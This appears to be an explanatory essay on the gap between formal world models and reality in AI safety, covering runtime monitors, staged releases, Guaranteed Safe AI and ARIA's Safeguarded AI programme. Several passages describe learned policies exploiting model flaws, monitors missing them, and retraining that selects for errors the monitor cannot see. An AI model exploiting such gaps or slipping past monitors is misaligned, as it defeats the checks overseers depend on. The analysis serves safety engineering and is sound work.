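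A weighted monitor gives some predictions and outcomes more influence than others. Here, Henzinger and colleagues gave full weight to transitions out of the group and a weight of 0.05 to all others. The weighted monitor detected the mismatch earlier than the unweighted one, although its interval shrank more slowly. Weights can also suppress irrelevant alarms. In a second example, about bank loans, the model was wrong about who applies but right about how often each group gets a loan. A monitor that checked only the loan decisions correctly raised no alarm about fairness.

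In both examples, the researchers knew which transitions mattered. They say they have no principled way to derive weights from a specification, and suggest that methods for adjusting rewards in reinforcement learning might help. Choosing weights to detect exploitation is harder, because engineers who knew which error a policy depends on could correct the model instead.

Average prediction error is more useful when the policy exploits the same flaw in the model over and over. The model's predictions would have been wrong within seconds for the walking robots that fell in every physics test. The average is least useful when exploiting a flaw earns reward at almost every step but causes harm once in a thousand trips.

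A model's long record of accuracy also slows detection. Suppose the 80% model is correct for a million tosses and the coin then becomes fair. The monitor needs about 6,000 more tosses to detect the change, compared with 150 if it had just started. Engineers can restart the monitor regularly, but they have to divide the permitted error probability among the restarts.

### When the alarm comes too late

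For the late-braking car, a monitor detects the wet road too late, just as the single-model shield does. An alarm is useful only if there is a safe action and enough time to take it.

Bohrer and colleagues' robot can always stop, and it drives slowly enough that stopping is modelled as instantaneous. Aircraft cannot stop in flight, so in Mitsch and Platzer's example of two aircraft on a possible collision course, the evasive manoeuvre is to fly in a circle. In the model, an aircraft may do this only from certain positions.

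A fallback also needs justification. Engineers usually prove it safe in the same model that the alarm has just contradicted. Mitsch and Platzer's theorem about physical violations guarantees safety only if the fallback takes over at the start of the violation and the system then follows the model. On the wet road, the model is wrong about emergency braking itself. Mitsch and Platzer noted in 2016 that no guarantee is possible unless there is a known limit on how far the real system departs from the model. Without such a limit, the fallback is only the best available attempt to reduce the harm.

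Software is often easier to recover because engineers can restore an earlier version, but doing so does not undo every effect. In the key-value store that regenerated its values, a monitor that compares only checksums can detect a wrong value when a client requests it, but the original value is already lost.

### Releasing a policy in stages

If an alarm may come too late, engineers can at least limit how much is at risk when it does. Krentsel and colleagues recommend four stages for software, each of which has to succeed before the next begins:

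1. Replay and simulation, in which the program processes recorded or simulated situations.
2. Shadow deployment, in which it receives live data but its outputs do not affect users.
3. A canary release to a small group of users.
4. A gradual release to everyone, with automatic health checks and a rollback procedure that engineers have already tested.

Replayed recordings and shadow deployment are limited tests of a trained policy because, as with test data from a cautious driver, another controller decides what happens. Shadow deployment can show that the driver is braking 60 metres before the line when the policy would not be, but not what would have happened if the policy had been driving. The canary release is the first stage in which the policy's own actions affect what happens next on the real system.

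Small rollout stages limit harm but also reveal fewer problems. If a policy causes an accident once in 1,000 trips, a canary release of 100 trips has only a 10% chance of revealing it. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 trips, which would cause three accidents on average.

Krentsel and colleagues want engineers to monitor every important requirement and assumption they can observe, and to decide in advance how to respond to each alert, such as by halting the release or activating a fallback. They also warn that monitors derived from the same requirements and model may share their omissions. For example, if glare hides the line from the car's camera, a monitor that uses the same camera will miss the line too. They therefore recommend adding independent measurements.

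### Revising the model after an alarm

An alarm can also be the start of a repair. Krentsel and colleagues' procedure is to save the evidence, find out what was wrong, correct it, repeat the development and testing, and release the result gradually. The correction depends on the diagnosis:

| Diagnosis | What to change |
|---|---|
| The program breaks the requirements in conditions that the model covers | The program, plus a new test for the fault |
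| The requirements permit behaviour that people reject | The requirements and the tests based on them |
| Real conditions differ from the model in a way that matters | The model, tests, monitors or safeguards, and the program if necessary |

The wet road case belongs in the last row. Once engineers see the weaker braking in the logs, they can widen the model's range to 4–6 m/s², repeat the proof and retrain the agent on the worst case. The new policy then has to go through every stage again.

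Corrections can also go out of date. In an example from Krentsel and colleagues, engineers lengthen a timeout because a web service is slow, and they should undo the change once the service is fixed. Krentsel and colleagues recommend recording the evidence for each lesson, where it applies and when to review it. Without this record, a model that engineers widened because of one batch of worn brake pads could make every later policy unnecessarily cautious.

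Retraining after alarms also has a selection effect. Engineers correct the errors that the monitor detects, so the next policy can exploit only the errors that the monitor misses. Suppose the monitor allows 0.2 m/s² for sensor noise, and some roads permit braking of only 3.9 m/s². The monitor raises no alarm on those roads, but the retrained policy still crosses the line because it relies on braking of at least 4 m/s².

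## Can the gap ever be certified closed?

A certificate that the model omits nothing important would end the cycle of alarms, corrections and retraining. Nobody knows how to produce one for a system in an open and changing world, and there is a good argument that nobody can. Researchers disagree about how much a guarantee is worth without such a certificate.

### Guarantees relative to a world model

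*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the most ambitious case for formal guarantees. It calls for AI systems in critical roles to have a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the probability of a violation.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone are too weak. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without anyone intervening, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But other drivers may become more aggressive as they get used to such cars, and then the figure no longer applies. A model can include aggressive drivers before any car has met them. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten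 years, and a better theory of structures later helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

Their definition says that the world model should cover "all potential future effects" relevant to the specification and, "if feasible", overapproximate them conservatively. To overapproximate is to allow more behaviour than can really occur, as a generous range of braking strengths does. They rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

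| Level | World model | Why one might trust it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data | No explicit reason |
| 1 | A learned simulator that people cannot inspect | Its predictions |
| 2 | A learned collection of causal models | It gives enough weight to models that scientists have written |
| 3 | Causal models, perhaps produced with machine learning | Human experts have audited all of them |
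| 4 | A formal model of real phenomena | A proof that it correctly simplifies the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | There is no model to doubt |

Level 5 is possible only for modest specifications. For example, "the controller never commands more than 4 m/s² of braking" concerns only the controller's output, so a proof of it holds on any road. The proof doesn't show that the car stops before the line, because that depends on the road.

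Where engineers know or control the environment, they can write a model by hand, as they have for aircraft controllers. For more complicated settings, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write the world model as a program that people can read, although its predictions may be inaccurate. The model can also be learned from data. Learned models often make wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations, so the learner should keep a range of theories that fit the data and assign each a probability. Calculating these probabilities exactly is usually infeasible, but approximations improve with more computation.

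Physics is the most demanding basis for a model, and the specification must also keep the system within conditions where physical theories are known to be accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues add that even perfect physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that people must learn by observation. Human behaviour is probably too complex for a model that is both accurate and readable, so they would use a nondeterministic model that allows a set of possible behaviours for each person.

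They also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough. Part of their answer is that a model can take account of its own unreliability. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For a car that acts ten times a second, an ε of 0.0001 guarantees about a 90% chance of avoiding failure over 100 seconds, but only 3% over an hour. To guarantee 99.9% over an hour, ε would have to be about one in 36 million. These guarantees are conservative because the formula counts every error as a failure. A more serious problem is that an ε measured on a cautious driver's trips may be far too small for a policy that training has steered towards the model's errors.

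Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that carries out complicated plans reliably. They reason that if an AI can predict the world that well, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. The argument doesn't show that people could read or check such a model, and it doesn't help with accidental exploitation, since the late-braking car can cross the line without understanding the world.

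Dalrymple and colleagues' most convincing reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Once "the brakes deliver at least 4 m/s²" is written down, someone can measure it. They also recommend monitoring the model during operation and having a trustworthy backup controller, and suggest that engineers could authorise a system for a limited time and verify it again before extending its use.

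### Why a fuller model moves the question

Krentsel and colleagues draw on Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) that a proof of correctness within a model cannot show that the model represents the world adequately. To certify that the model gap is closed, engineers would have to show that the model includes every condition that could affect whether behaviour is acceptable. A proof within the model cannot show this because it can use only what the model already includes.

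Suppose engineers add wet roads to the model of the braking car and prove that a new policy stops the car on them. They still need to know whether the new model omits anything important, such as a delay in the brakes. If they add the delay, the same question arises about the revised model.

Testing in the real world avoids relying on a model but covers only the conditions testers can create or happen to meet. A complete formal description of the world would itself be a model, so someone would have to check that too. Even a complete model could become incomplete as hardware, users and attackers change. Releasing a system can cause such changes, as when drivers learn to take advantage of cautious self-driving cars.

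Dalrymple and colleagues mention a real failure of this kind, in which attackers defeated formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. They propose proving the hardware correct as well, using physics-based proofs and starting with simple sensors and processors. This would prevent many attacks, but by Krentsel and colleagues' argument, the guarantee would then depend on whether the physical model of the hardware is complete.

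Krentsel and colleagues don't expect more capable AI to end the problem. Better agents may find the common omissions but miss the rare ones, such as many machines failing together because they all depend on the same service. Each further omission may take more effort to find.

### What one can certify about an adder

The argument applies to open and changing settings, but Krentsel and colleagues give an example of a bounded one. An 8-bit adder takes two numbers from 0 to 255 and must output (x + y) mod 256, which wraps around to 0 after 255. The model can include all 65,536 possible input pairs and the circuit's Boolean logic, and the requirement is exact. If this is all that anyone wants from the adder, engineers can certify that both the requirement gap and the model gap are closed.

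The certificate does not cover timing, power consumption, heat tolerance or behaviour after a fault. In a simple adder, for example, a carry takes a little time to pass through each binary digit. When an eight-bit adder adds 1 to 255, the carry has to pass through all eight digits. If the clock is too fast and the computer reads the result when the carry has passed through only four, it gets 240 instead of 0.

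Suppose an optimiser can choose the clock speed and is rewarded for the number of additions per second. In the Boolean model the answers are right at any speed, so the optimiser chooses the fastest clock available. The certificate for addition is still valid, but the reward depends on timing, which the model leaves out. To prevent exploitation, engineers would have to close the gap for everything that affects the reward or the specification.

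The certificate also applies to a circuit design under fixed logical rules, and a manufactured chip can depart from those rules. A tester could run all 65,536 pairs through a chip in a fraction of a second, but a pass would show only that the chip added each pair correctly once, at one temperature and one clock speed. It would not rule out a fault that appears after a billion additions. Krentsel and colleagues say that digital models of hardware narrow the gap only as far as they represent the manufactured chip. The gap closes most completely in checking formal mathematical proofs, because a proof only has to be correct within the formal system.

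### What remains possible in an open world

A safety proof needs a model that allows everything the real system does, but the model doesn't have to represent every relevant condition. A car model that allows any braking strength from 2 to 6 m/s² covers wet roads. It also covers worn tyres and hot brakes, even if the modeller never thought of them, as long as the braking strength stays within that range. This is the best argument for Dalrymple and colleagues' conservative models.

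But nobody can prove that the range is wide enough or that it covers the right quantity. The robot arm's model lacked a delay, so the arm became unstable even though the model's ranges contained about half a million test cases. Engineers also can't keep widening the range, because if the model allows the brakes to fail completely, no policy that drives towards the line is safe.

The argument doesn't rule out statistical bounds either, because they don't require a complete model. A bound from failure-free test runs covers even unknown causes of failure, as long as these occur as often in later use as in the tests. That condition is an empirical claim that no calculation can prove, because engineers cannot sample next year's traffic.

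The two positions are closer than they first appear, because Dalrymple and colleagues define their guarantees relative to a world model, and Krentsel and colleagues accept that such proofs are valid. They differ more about what the proofs can justify. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that quantitative guarantees could show that an AI system meets a level of risk society has agreed to accept. Krentsel and colleagues think that when AI agents build a critical system from scratch, nobody can yet justify high confidence in it without safeguards such as isolation, monitoring and gradual release.

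### Guarantees that evidence can revise

Several researchers hold a middle position, in which a guarantee states its scope and the evidence for it, and lapses when new evidence contradicts an assumption. Krentsel and colleagues themselves recommend a written assurance argument that links each safety claim to its evidence, assumptions, approved scope and the conditions that would invalidate it. For the braking car, engineers might write:

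- **Claim:** the policy stops before the line from speeds of up to 20 m/s.
- **Assumption:** the brakes deliver at least 4 m/s² and respond without delay.
- **Evidence:** a proof for the model, and a stated number of test stops with this policy on dry and wet roads.
- **The claim lapses if:** a monitor records weaker braking, someone changes the brake software, or the policy is trained further.

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) develop this position for cars, drones and robots that use large pretrained AI models. They would prove only properties that engineers can state precisely and check independently. Conformance testing would check the symbolic model against physical behaviour, and a simple verified controller would take over when a monitor detects that the conditions for safe operation no longer hold.

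Zheng and colleagues keep proof and measurement apart. Tests can help engineers decide how uncertain a drone may be about a landing site before it should abort, but the resulting threshold is empirical, not a formal guarantee. They therefore oppose combining proofs, test results and field observations into a single confidence score. If a camera system misses a pedestrian, for instance, all later reasoning can be formally correct but apply to a scene without the pedestrian.

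Zheng and colleagues also want the safety argument to be kept up to date after release. New weather conditions might invalidate the measurements behind a threshold without making the system unsafe, so engineers would repeat those measurements and keep the rest of the argument. A replacement component that meets the same contract as the old one might need only local checks. Zheng and colleagues list the rules for such revisions as an open research problem.

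*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes world models that an agent learns from experience and a verifier can analyse. Verification would then be a continuing "calibration" between the learned model and the real environment. The agent would estimate how wrong its model is in each region, and the verifier would use that estimate to decide how far ahead the agent may plan or whether it may enter that region at all.

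Delgrange gives the example of a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse and has trained mostly in the main corridor. The robot finds a shortcut that appears to offer a high reward. The learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts use it and the robot has hardly ever been there. This is a typical opportunity for exploitation, and the verifier should mark the route as uncertified.

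One way to do this is to keep every model consistent with the data and accept a new policy only if it is an improvement in all of them. With so few visits to the shortcut, some of these models could still contain dangerous traffic there, so the agent would have to stay in the corridor until it had more data.

Delgrange presents this as a research agenda. Existing estimates of a model's error are conservative and often assume a fixed dataset or a fully explored environment. Methods that compare all plausible models need a lot of data and do not scale to large systems. Theorems for deep neural networks now exist, but they do not come with practical algorithms that use the world model to choose actions. The approach would also miss errors in familiar places if those errors depend on something the robot cannot sense.

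### How the Safeguarded AI programme changed

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme that tries to make such guarantees practical. The programme began in 2024 under Dalrymple. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

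The plan has changed twice. In November 2025, ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop specialised machine learning for the programme. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, so many of the abilities the team would have developed were likely to arrive anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

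It then dropped the planned second phase of cyber-physical applications, in which software controls or guides physical processes, and turned to cybersecurity. Projects from the first phase continue to their scheduled end. One models pharmaceutical supply chains, based on interviews with more than 80 people who work in them.

ARIA's programme web page, *Safeguarded AI*, also attributes this change to the pace of AI progress. The programme had set out to demonstrate a safer way of giving people access to powerful AI, assuming that developers might not make high-risk models openly available. ARIA says events have disproved this assumption. In the revised programme thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Dalrymple also said that feedback comes faster in information technology than in other fields.

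The model gap does not appear in any of these explanations, so the change is not evidence that models of physical systems were too inaccurate. The programme also did not get far enough with its physical applications to show that the models were accurate enough.

Cybersecurity also has a model gap, because attackers look for whatever a proof leaves out. Encouragingly, formally verified software in HACMS, a US defence research programme, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter that carries people. ARIA's 2026 funding call invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack verified systems, which can reveal omissions that no proof would find.

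Physical systems remain a later aim. Ammann describes future applications in energy, transport and medical devices, some with a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller that engineers certify as one system. The thesis still includes checking during operation whether observations fit the mathematical model of the environment. Ammann expects that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions behind them, which people will have to audit carefully. The programme is due to end in late 2027.
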